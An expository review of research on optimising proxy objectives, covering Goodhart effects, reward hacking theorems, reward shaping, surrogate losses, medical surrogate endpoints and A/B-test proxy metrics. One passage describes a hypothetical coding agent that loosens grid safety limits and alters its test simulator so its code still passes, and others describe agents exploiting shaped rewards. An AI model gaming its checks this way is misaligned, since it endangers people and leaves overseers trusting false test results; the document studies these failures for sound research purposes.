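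Optimising a proxy that increases with everything people care about always leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. But every point on the frontier, including the one people like least, is provably the unique best state for some proxy of this kind. In one example, a restaurant trains a software agent using a proxy that increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some proxies like this still lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely.

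Omitting an attribute can be better than including it with a bad weight. Suppose G = 2a + b, where a and b are non-negative and a² + b² is at most 1. Maximising the proxy a + 2b, which reverses the weights, yields 80% of the best possible G. Maximising a alone yields 89%, and maximising b alone yields only 45%. If the constraint is instead a + b ≤ 1, the reversed weights yield 50% and a alone yields 100%. Leaving out a minor attribute does little harm here because neither attribute can fall below zero.

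A proxy can also fail by rewarding something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a valuable goal through an intermediate state. After reaching the goal, it must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy is correct except that it also rewards the intermediate state, at one-twentieth of the goal's reward. Staying in the intermediate state then earns the highest average M, so an optimal agent never goes on to the goal.

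Cross and colleagues also consider proxies that agree with G in almost every state. At a railway junction with two switches, three of the four settings have values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth causes a crash and has a value of 0. A proxy that is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1 will cause a crash if fully optimised. An error limit that holds for every policy would prevent this. If the proxy M is never more than ε away from G, maximising M loses at most 2ε, because M can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one by at most ε each. A limit on the average error, or on the error in tested cases, does not give this protection.

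These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not that people are likely to pick them. Cross and colleagues say this too, and add that their proxy with a narrow spike at the worst state is not a natural one. A model can be used to estimate how likely harm is only if it includes some assumption about which goals, proxies and environments tend to occur.

### How much information does a safe proxy need?

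In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy make such an assumption and calculate how much information about the true objective a proxy must contain to be safe. In their model, a designer's true objective G scores outcomes from −1 to 1. The designer gives an agent a proxy M, fixed in advance. The agent then learns how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome and adopts the policy with the highest expected M.

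The paper defines catastrophe relative to two baselines. The contemporary value is the best expected G from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of G. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. The primordial value is the best expected G when a fully informed agent maximises a reward function that has nothing to do with G. If a superintelligent robot maximised a random function of its camera images, it might rearrange the world into something nobody wanted. Marklund and colleagues expect this to be much worse than the robot falling over. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two baselines.

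One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most cuts are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes, which creates a serious risk of a large blackout. By contrast, an agent taking random actions would struggle even to get a change accepted.

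The main theorem gives a minimum for the information that M must carry about G if expected performance is to reach the threshold c:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [c·log₂(c/q) + (1 − c)·log₂((1 − c)/(1 − q))].

Here q is the primordial value plus half a standard deviation. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent would produce it if it tried, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. The designer cannot send this much information in a shorter message, whether as computer code or a set of human preferences.

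The term in square brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a good outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer does not know which outcomes will be possible. In effect, the agent goes down M's ranking and takes the first outcome it can achieve. If only one outcome in a million is achievable, roughly the top million outcomes have to be mostly good.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes of data, and that the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much information.

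### Which assumptions produce the result?

The bound depends heavily on how bad the primordial value is. With c = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the term in brackets is only 2.3 bits. Even if p is one in a billion, the total is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. That is a lot of information about what people want, but not obviously out of reach. To get a terabyte per outcome with the same c, q would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. The astronomical estimate therefore assumes that almost everything a misdirected optimiser could bring about is worthless.

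The theorem assumes this gap between the baselines. The paper's simplest version treats the share of safe outcomes and the share of safe policies as separate numbers, and sets the outcome share lower. The robot story makes the gap plausible, but a random reward function might also be easy to satisfy, for example by pointing the camera at a particular pattern. We don't know how often that would leave everyone else unharmed.

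The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, however similar. People and trained reward models, however, generalise between similar outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value and p refers to whole groups. They argue that p may stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be achievable in the same environments. This argument works for narrow groups. But if one group is as broad as "the grid keeps running normally" and a capable agent could achieve it in half of all environments, the minimum in the example above drops to about five bits. The theorem then no longer rules out a five-bit proxy, though this doesn't show that such a proxy would be safe.

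A further assumption is that an outcome's value is unrelated to whether it is achievable. This is doubtful for human goals, because people tend to value things they have experienced, such as working power grids, which are therefore achievable.

Finally, M scores only outcomes, not how the agent produced them. The theorem does not cover designs that reward particular actions instead, such as training the agent to imitate people. Marklund and colleagues reply that very capable AI is attractive mainly because it could do things nobody knows how to do, such as cure a disease, and that this requires rewarding outcomes. Their argument is strongest for such uses. They also point out that developers often stop training early and deploy a system with fixed parameters. Such a system does not explicitly maximise M, and they leave open whether it behaves as if it did.

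Goldilocks' Law, the paper's result on limited capability, needs much weaker assumptions about value. The agent starts from a uniform mix of the best uninformed policies. It then chooses a new mix that maximises λ times expected M, minus the KL divergence from the starting mix, so λ measures optimisation pressure. Some proxy and some positive λ give a higher expected G than the contemporary value, however few bits the designer can send, provided only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value.

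The proof uses M = ηG + noise, where η is a small positive number and the noise is independent of G. As λ rises from zero, expected G initially grows at η times the average variance of G across the starting policies. More generally, the initial rate is the average covariance between M and G across those policies, so any proxy with a positive covariance helps at first. With only a few bits, η must be tiny, and the gain may be too. The theorem also does not establish how large λ can become before G falls back to its starting value.

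## Which proxies can be maximised without harm?

Maximising some proxies provably does no harm to G. The simplest case is a proxy M that ranks options exactly as G does, such as M = G² when G is never negative. An optimiser that picks one option from a list then makes the same choice with M as with G, however long the list is.

This guarantee fails when the options have uncertain outcomes. Suppose one investment yields G = 5 for certain, and another yields 9 or 0 with equal probability. The certain investment has the higher expected G, at 5 against 4.5. But its expected M is 25, against 40.5 for the gamble, so an optimiser of expected M takes the gamble. For expected M to rank all options, including gambles, as expected G does, M must equal aG + b, where a is positive. This matters for trained agents because a policy usually leads to a range of possible outcomes, and training compares policies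 by their expected M.

### Adding rewards without changing the best policy

Reinforcement learning allows another safe change. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly observes the current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The old state and the action determine the probability of each possible new state. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy's value is its expected total discounted reward. Here G is that value under the true reward function, and M is the value under the proxy.

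When true rewards are rare, designers often add extra ones as hints, a practice known as reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point. Lecture slides by Klassen (2016) show the same problem on a short track. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a shaping bonus adds 3 for each step forward. A step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent that goes back and forth forever collects more reward than one that finishes.

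Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. On Klassen's track, with no discounting and potentials that rise by 3 per step, moving forward earns a bonus of 3 and moving back costs an extra 3. Going back and forth then loses 2 per round trip, just as it did before shaping.

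The proof is short when γ is below 1. Along any path, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + …

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀). This term depends on the starting state and not on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best and near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

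*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora) showed that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one without them that adds the potentials to its initial value estimates. The potentials therefore act as an initial guess, which experience can correct. A good guess, such as a potential that reflects the distance to the goal, can shorten training substantially.

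However, M here is the true reward plus a bonus, so the designer must already be able to measure the true reward. Shaping helps when learning is slow, but it does not provide a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure.

### Proxies that never reverse a comparison

A proxy M that doesn't contain the true reward G might still be safe if raising M could never lower G. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises this idea by calling M and G hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable M may score two policies equally when G scores one higher.

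Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.1 and doing nothing else gives M = 0.1 and G = 0.1, while always cleaning only the kitchen gives M = 0 and G = 1. The first policy therefore scores higher on M despite scoring lower on G.

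Skalse and colleagues proved that if the policy set includes some policy and all small changes to its action probabilities, M and G can be unhackable only in two cases. Either they rank all the policies identically, or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds in every finite environment.

The reason is geometric. We can represent a policy as a point with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. Each coordinate is the number of times we expect the policy to take that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function defines a direction in which value rises fastest. Let m and g be unit vectors in the directions for M and G, with an angle θ between them. A small step in the direction m − g changes M in proportion to 1 − cos θ and G in proportion to −(1 − cos θ), so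 M rises and G falls unless θ is zero.

The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies and consider only those within a small margin of the best, or if we consider only nearly deterministic policies.

The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones. We can start with M equal to G and slowly rotate its direction until M first ties two policies that G ranks differently. At that moment M differs from G but has not reversed any pair. Skalse and colleagues concluded that a useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite set containing at least two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on a single line. Along a line, every reward function rises, falls or stays constant, so any two that are not constant rank either every pair of policies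 the same way or every pair in opposite ways.

Restricting the policies therefore makes safe proxies possible, but the construction starts from G, so a designer who doesn't know G can't use it. It also doesn't make an existing proxy safe.

The same paper shows that even with an accurate reward function, planning with an inaccurate model of the environment can reverse the ranking of policies, though a short planning horizon limits the damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's transition probabilities are wrong by at most δ in total variation. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, if one policy is better than another by more than about 100δ under the model, the other cannot be better by more than about 100δ in reality. With γ = 0.99, this threshold rises to about 10,000δ.

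Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts every reversal, even those the optimiser would never encounter. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy undervalues doing so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the best policy under the current proxy. This is much closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether optimising the proxy leads to something worse than the reference policy.

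### Why the true objective can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studies the path an optimiser takes between policies. In a finite environment, the points for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-faced shape whose corners are deterministic policies. Maximising M means moving as far as possible in M's direction without leaving the polytope.

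The angle θ between M and G measures how much they differ, after any part of the rewards that cannot affect the ranking of policies has been removed. θ is one of several distances researchers use to compare reward functions, and economists use a similar angle to analyse incentive contracts.

In a simple example, the feasible region is a flat shape with corners at (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2), and the proxy is M = y. An optimiser starting at (1, 0) moves straight up until it meets the sloping edge at (1, 1.5). It can then raise M only by following the edge left to (0, 2). The table shows what happens to three possible true objectives.

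| Objective | Angle from M | Start (1, 0) | Edge (1, 1.5) | End (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M = y | 0° | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| G = x + y | 45° | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| G = 0.3x + y | 17° | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| G = y − x | 45° | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |

Inside the shape, all three objectives rise because each is less than 90° from M. When the path turns at the edge, x + y starts to fall. An objective can fall there only if its angle from M, θ, is larger than the 27° between M and the perpendicular to the edge. The objective 0.3x + y is too close to M to fall. The objective y − x is as far from M as x + y is, but it keeps rising because the path turns towards it.

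A real polytope has many faces, and each turn makes the path less aligned with M. As optimisation continues, more of the possible true objectives would therefore fall.

Karwowski and colleagues measured how often G falls in four kinds of small simulated environment: grids, grids with a cliff, trees, and environments with randomly generated transitions. They drew a true reward function at random and made ten proxies by blending it with a second random one. They increased optimisation pressure by making the agent's behaviour less random. G rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

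The 19.3% figure counts every drop, however small. Small drops were much more common than large ones, and in regressions on later sets of runs, the average drop was roughly 1% to 3% of the gap between the worst and best policies. Drops tended to be larger at wider angles, but the angle explained only about 8% of the variation. The number of states made no significant difference. Since both the rewards and the proxies were random, the figure does not estimate how often proxies chosen by people fail.

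### Stopping at the turn

An optimiser can avoid the fall by stopping in time. Karwowski and colleagues' rule needs an upper limit θ on the angle between M and G. At each step, it divides the gain in M by the distance moved in visit counts, and stops before the first step for which

gain in M / distance < sin θ × (length of M's reward vector).

When this inequality holds, the step is more than 90° − θ from M's direction. Some reward function within θ of M is then more than 90° from the step, so the step would reduce that reward. As long as the inequality fails, no G within θ of M falls.

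In the example, M gains 1 per unit of distance inside the shape and 0.45 along the edge. With a limit of 45°, sin θ is 0.71, so the rule stops at the edge. This is the best stopping point if G = x + y. But if G = y − x, stopping there loses 1.5 of the 2 that G would finally reach. The rule cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the size of the angle.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up a substantial amount of true reward. The average loss was about 44% in the cliff environments, 41% in grids with a rewarded path, 30% in other grids, 21% in trees and 10% in random environments. The median loss in random environments was only about 0.1%, so a minority of runs accounted for most of the loss there.

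Stopping early often did worse than optimising fully, even when optimising fully would have caused a drop in G. Karwowski and colleagues' regression for those runs implies that stopping early helps on average only if the drop exceeds about 21% of the range, far more than the typical drop. They recommend the method mainly when avoiding a drop in G is essential.

The guarantee also holds only if the true angle is within the assumed limit. If the angle is larger, the result can be as bad as optimising without the rule. Estimating the angle requires some measurements of G, perhaps from expert judgement, and the visit counts take a lot of computation in large environments.

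Correlation can play a similar role to the angle. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider Skalse and colleagues' standard too restrictive and judge a proxy relative to a base policy. They require only that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation r across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They count it as hacking when optimising M leaves G lower than it was under the base policy.

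They prove that the right penalty for leaving the base policy gives a lower limit on the improvement in G. To see how, measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and split the true reward into r times the proxy reward plus a remainder uncorrelated with it. The new policy's gain in G is then at least

r × (gain in M) − √((1 − r²)·χ²).

Here χ² is the average squared proportional change in how often the agent visits each state and action. Suppose χ² is 0.25 and M gains 0.4 standard deviations. If r = 0.9, G must gain at least 0.14 standard deviations. If r = 0.5, the formula allows G to fall by up to 0.23, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

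Like a limit on Rényi divergence, this penalty strongly discourages the extreme policies that a KL penalty fails to prevent when errors are heavy-tailed.

### A proxy that works in supervised learning

In machine learning, too, fully optimising a proxy can provably lead to the right result. A classifier computes a score for an input, such as an email, and predicts one class, such as spam, if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. G is the classifier's accuracy. Maximising accuracy directly is computationally intractable for many types of classifier, because each prediction is either right or wrong and small changes in the score usually make no difference. Developers therefore minimise a smoother penalty, called a surrogate loss, so M is the negative of that loss.

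Surrogate losses depend on the margin, which is the score when the true class is positive and minus the score when the true class is negative. Exponential loss is e^(−margin), and hinge loss is the larger of 1 − margin and zero. Both penalise confident mistakes heavily.

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (2006), Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out which surrogate losses lead to the right predictions. They call a loss calibrated if, whenever one class is more likely than the other, predicting the less likely class always gives a higher expected loss than the best possible score does. Suppose 70% of emails with certain features are spam, and a positive score predicts spam. Under exponential loss, the best score for these emails is 0.42, with an expected loss of 0.917. Any score of zero or below has an expected loss of at least 1, so minimising the expected loss leads to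 the correct prediction.

The test is simple for convex losses, whose curves never bend downwards. The loss must have a well-defined, negative slope at a margin of zero. Exponential and hinge loss both pass. A loss equal to e^(−2·margin) for negative margins and e^(−margin) for positive ones fails because it has a kink at zero, though it looks just as reasonable. Whenever the probability of spam is between one third and two thirds, the score that minimises this loss is exactly zero, which doesn't indicate which class is more likely.

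Calibration also limits the damage from incomplete optimisation. Let e be the classifier's error rate minus the lowest achievable error rate. Bartlett and colleagues proved that

ψ(e) ≤ surrogate loss − lowest achievable surrogate loss,

where the function ψ depends on the loss. It is e for hinge loss and 1 − √(1 − e²) for exponential loss. If the surrogate loss is within 0.01 of its minimum, the error rate is at most 1 percentage point above its own minimum with hinge loss, and at most 14 points with exponential loss. No tighter limit of this form is possible.

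A calibrated loss can still rank two classifiers wrongly. Suppose classifier A is right 90% of the time with a margin of 5 and wrong 10% of the time with a margin of −5. Classifier B is right 60% of the time with a margin of 0.1 and wrong 40% of the time with a margin of −0.1. Exponential loss is about 14.9 for A and 0.99 for B, so B scores better despite making four times as many errors. Exponential loss and accuracy are therefore a hackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' definition. But calibration guarantees that accuracy approaches its maximum as the surrogate loss approaches its minimum.

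This guarantee is possible because the designers know exactly what G is. Accuracy is hard to optimise but easy to measure on labelled examples, so mathematicians can choose a surrogate to match it. The classifier also has no influence on which emails arrive or whether they are spam, whereas a reinforcement learning agent's actions affect which states it reaches next. And if the classifier can be any function, it can improve its score on one input without worsening its score on another, so it avoids the trade-offs that make the optimisation path change direction in a polytope.

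Real classifiers are less flexible. If the best one available has a hinge loss 0.2 above the overall minimum, the theorem allows its error rate to be up to 20 percentage points above the lowest achievable. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the labels. If hurried raters labelled the emails, a perfect optimiser would learn to predict the raters' decisions, including their systematic mistakes.

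## How do past experiments show which proxy to pick?

Most goals are harder to define than a classifier's accuracy. When nobody can define G exactly, the best available evidence is often a set of past experiments that measured both M and G. These experiments show whether changes that raised M also raised G, which may not be true even if people with a high M tend to have a high G.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

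A trial may need thousands of patients and many years to show that a drug prevents deaths. Researchers therefore often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which responds sooner. Here M is the surrogate and G is survival or another outcome that matters to patients.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test for any effect of the treatment on M must also be a valid test for any effect on G. In practice, M must predict G, and among patients with the same history of M, the death rate must not depend on the treatment:

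death rate given M's history and the treatment = death rate given M's history.

This condition fails if the treatment affects survival by a route that bypasses M, so it resembles the bottleneck test for the nail factory. A surrogate that meets the condition for some treatments may not meet it for others. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

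Even for a single treatment, a suitable surrogate can be hard to define. Prentice considered judging breast cancer screening by the number of advanced cancers. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that screened and unscreened women with advanced cancer face the same risk.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows that a treatment can improve a surrogate and still increase deaths. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. CAST enrolled heart attack survivors with at least six extra beats an hour, and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs had suppressed. In the final analysis of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of 755 patients on the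 drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo.

The drugs reduced the extra beats (M), as intended. If they had affected survival only through the extra beats, and fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, the patients who took them should have died less often. Instead they died more often, and the investigators could not explain why.

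VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, calls this pattern the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves M, and M is strongly and positively correlated with G, yet the treatment lowers G. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, list three causes. The treatment may directly harm patients more than the improvement in M helps them. Another factor, such as general fitness, may make M and G correlate by raising both. Or the treatment may improve M in patients who gain little from that improvement and worsen M in patients who depend on M.

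The last cause can produce the paradox even if the treatment affects health only through M. Suppose M has no effect on health in half the patients, and each unit of M adds 2 units of health in the other half. A drug raises M by 3 in the first half and lowers it by 1 in the second. On average, the drug raises M by 1 and each unit of M adds 1 unit of health, but the drug lowers average health by 1.

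### From one trial to many

A surrogate that meets Prentice's criterion can still produce the paradox, because the criterion concerns whether an effect exists, not its direction. Checking the criterion also requires a trial that measured G, and the result applies only to the treatments in that trial. To use M in a new trial without waiting for G, researchers need evidence from several earlier trials.

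Each earlier trial provides one pair of numbers, the effect on M and the effect on G. These effects can be weakly correlated across trials even when M predicts well which patients will survive. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives the example of a cancer drug whose risk of lethal toxicity rises with the benefit it delivers through M. Patients with a better M still live longer, but drugs that improve M more may not extend life at all.

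With enough trials, statisticians can estimate the probability that a new treatment that improves M will harm patients. Suppose that the observed effects on M and the true effects on G are jointly normal across trials, with averages of zero and a correlation of 0.6. If a new drug's observed effect on M is one standard deviation above zero, the probability that it lowers G is 23%. For that probability to fall below 5%, the observed effect on M would have to be at least 2.2 standard deviations above zero. The risk also depends on the averages. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues show that the risk is small even when the correlation is weak, if almost every treatment of that kind has helped patients.

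### Proxy quality

Medicine rarely has more than a few dozen comparable trials, whereas a large technology company may have hundreds. In an A/B test, the company shows a change, such as a new recommendation algorithm, to a random group of users and compares them with a control group. G is the long-term outcome the company cares about (its "north star metric"), such as how many people still use the product months later. Most changes barely move G during a test of one or two weeks, so teams use metrics that respond faster to decide which changes to launch.

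Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between the effect on M that a team observes and the true effect on G. The observed effect is the true effect on M plus noise, because a different random split of the users would give a slightly different result. The noise is independent of the true effects, so it adds to the variance of the observed effect without changing its covariance with G. It follows that

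proxy quality = latent correlation / √(1 + noise variance / effect variance).

The latent correlation is the correlation between the true effects on M and on G. The effect variance is how much the true effect on M varies from one experiment to another. The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of users, so the best proxy depends on the size of the experiment.

For example, proxy A follows G closely but is noisy, while proxy B follows G less closely but is precise. The table compares them in a small experiment and in one with 40 times as many users. If effects and noise are normally distributed and average effects are zero, the chance of getting the direction of G right is 1/2 + arcsin(quality)/π.

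| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent correlation | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Noise ratio, small experiment | 4 | 0.25 |
| Quality, small experiment | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Chance of the right direction | 63% | 68% |
| Noise ratio, large experiment | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Quality, large experiment | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Chance of the right direction | 83% | 70% |

A overtakes B once the experiment has 2.75 times as many users as the small one. Adding users reduces the noise but cannot raise B's quality above its latent correlation of 0.6.

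When a team selects the best of several changes, the winner's expected effect on G is also proportional to the proxy's quality, because the errors are normal. So for experiments of a given size, the proxy with the higher quality is better however many candidates there are. But a team with a limited number of users can test more candidates only by making each experiment smaller. The next table assumes the team has enough users for 40 of the small experiments and splits those users equally among equally promising candidates. Gains are in standard deviations of the true effect on G.

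| Candidates | Users per candidate, relative to the small experiment | Expected gain with A | Expected gain with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

A team with only a few ideas should use A, but a team with dozens should use B, which will then give it a larger gain than any it could achieve with A. Harder selection favours the more precise proxy here because testing more candidates makes every measurement noisier, whereas in the heavy-tailed example it favoured the noisier proxy.

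### Building a composite proxy

Teams can also combine several metrics into a weighted average. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and maximise the quality of the average. This is mathematically the same as choosing the portfolio of shares with the highest ratio of return to risk. A metric's "return" is the covariance of its true effects with those on G, and the "risk" comes from the variation in the observed effects, including noise. Adding a metric that carries the same information as one already in the average therefore helps little, like adding a share that always moves with one the investor already holds.

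Suppose the true effects on A and B have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, and their noise is independent. The best composite for the small experiment puts 24% of the weight on A and 76% on B, and has a quality of 0.62. In the large experiment, the best weights are 74% on A and 26% on B, and the quality is 0.88. Combining the metrics helps more in the small experiment, where the better single proxy has a quality of only 0.54.

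The latent correlation is hard to estimate because M and G are measured on the same users. If the treatment group includes unusually keen users, both metrics go up even when the change has no effect. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with 1,500 simulated tests in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise variance is twice the effect variance. The observed effects then have a correlation of about 0.53, so a team that relied on it would greatly overrate the proxy. The problem is realistic, since many of the company's own metrics had a noise correlation of about 0.6 with the north star.

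To remove the shared noise, they fit a hierarchical model, which treats each test's true effects as a draw from a normal distribution common to all tests, and the observed effects as the true effects plus noise. They estimate the size of the noise from the variation among users within each test, and attribute the remaining variation between tests to true effects. A simpler alternative is to split each test's users randomly into two halves, then compare the effect on M in one half with the effect on G in the other. Because the halves contain different users, their noise is independent and on average adds nothing to the covariance.

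Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on 307 A/B tests from a large recommendation system, using three metrics that experts had picked. They fitted the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the rest, repeating this until every test had been used for evaluation. They compared their composite with an older, fixed-weight one on sensitivity and proxy score. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a metric moved significantly. Among tests in which the north star moved significantly, the proxy score is the share in which the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, minus the share in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction.

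| Metric | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New composite | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Older composite | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Metric 1 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Metric 2 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Metric 3 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The new composite came first on both score and quality, though its lead over the older one was modest. A quality of 0.30 is still low. Under the normal model, a proxy with that quality predicts the direction of the change in G correctly about 60% of the time. The quality is probably low because many of the tested changes had very little effect on G.

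The two criteria rank the single metrics differently. Metric 1 has a much better score than metric 2, but metric 2 has higher quality. The score depends on noisy estimates of G, which share noise with the proxies, and it excludes tests in which the north star did not clearly move. Quality avoids both problems but relies on the hierarchical model. A team choosing between these two metrics would have to decide which criterion's weaknesses matter less.

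### Blending the proxy with the north star

Sometimes a team can measure G by the end of the test, but only imprecisely. It must then decide how far to trust M when the two disagree. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a rule developed at Netflix. The team takes a weighted average of the observed effects on M and G, and launches the change if this average is more than z standard errors above zero. The aim is to maximise the average gain in G from launched changes. For experiments above a minimum size, the best weights are approximately proportional to

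[Σ + (1 + z²)N]⁻¹Γ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the true effects on M and G, N is the covariance matrix of the noise, and Γ lists the covariance between the true effect on each metric and the true effect on G. The formula is a regression that predicts the true effect on G from the observed effects, with a penalty on noisy metrics. As an experiment grows, N shrinks to zero and all the weight moves to G. A stricter launch threshold z increases the penalty, which favours precise metrics. When z = 0, the rule matches Tripuraneni and colleagues' composite if the noisy estimate of G is included as one of the metrics.

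Chou simulated programmes of 100 experiments in which the true effects on M and G had a correlation of 0.8 and M was much easier to measure. The formula gives M 93% of the weight with 1,000 users per group and 11% with 20,000. These percentages depend on the metrics' units. Effects on M were ten times as large as effects on G, so even at 11% M contributed slightly more than G to the variation in the average. The blended rule gained more than using either metric alone at every sample size, and kept this advantage when Chou replaced the normal distribution of effects with a heavy-tailed one.

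The simulations also showed that when a change had no effect on G, relying on M alone made a mistaken launch more likely as the experiments grew. In Chou's main setting, the probability of this mistake works out at about 28% with 1,000 users per group and 45% with 20,000. A change that does nothing for G can still move M, and a larger experiment detects that movement more reliably. Using G alone would have kept the error rate at 5%, while the blended rule's error rate fell towards 5% as the experiments grew.

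At Netflix, Chou estimated the weights from 15 A/B tests with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as M and plays as G. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of the groups and plays in about 25%. At the typical size of 5 million users per group, the formula put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about 2 million users, it put all the weight on clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays.

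At every size in this range, the blend had the highest expected return, and clicks alone did better than plays alone. But these returns are calculated from the fitted model, so they don't test whether the model is right. Fifteen tests is also a small sample for estimating how effects vary across a whole programme.

Chou's analysis supports running more, smaller experiments when the proxy is good and fewer, larger ones when it is poor. Chou proves that extra users are more useful in a new experiment than in existing ones when each existing experiment is already large enough to detect a worthwhile effect, the launch threshold is no stricter than about 2.4 standard errors, and the new idea is as promising as the old ones.

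### Keeping sensitivity and alignment apart

Proxy quality combines sensitivity (how often a metric detects a change) and alignment (how closely its effects follow those on G) in a single number. Some teams prefer to see the two separately, since they may care more about one. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, examined 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments at Google and found that the more sensitive metrics tended to be less aligned with the north star, the number of daily active users. They search for weighted averages of metrics on the Pareto frontier of sensitivity and alignment, and the team then chooses among them using its own judgement.

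Zito and colleagues tested one such proxy on more than 500 related experiments from the following six months. It moved significantly 8.5 times as often as the short-term north star did. The proxy also moved significantly in 72% of the experiments in which the long-term north star did, compared with about 40% for the short-term north star. In experiments where G clearly moved, the proxy never moved significantly in the opposite direction, although the team had seen this in under 1% of experiments in other analyses. These results are stronger evidence than a random split of old tests, because the team chose the weights before the later experiments ran. However, the alignment measure still used noisy estimates of G.

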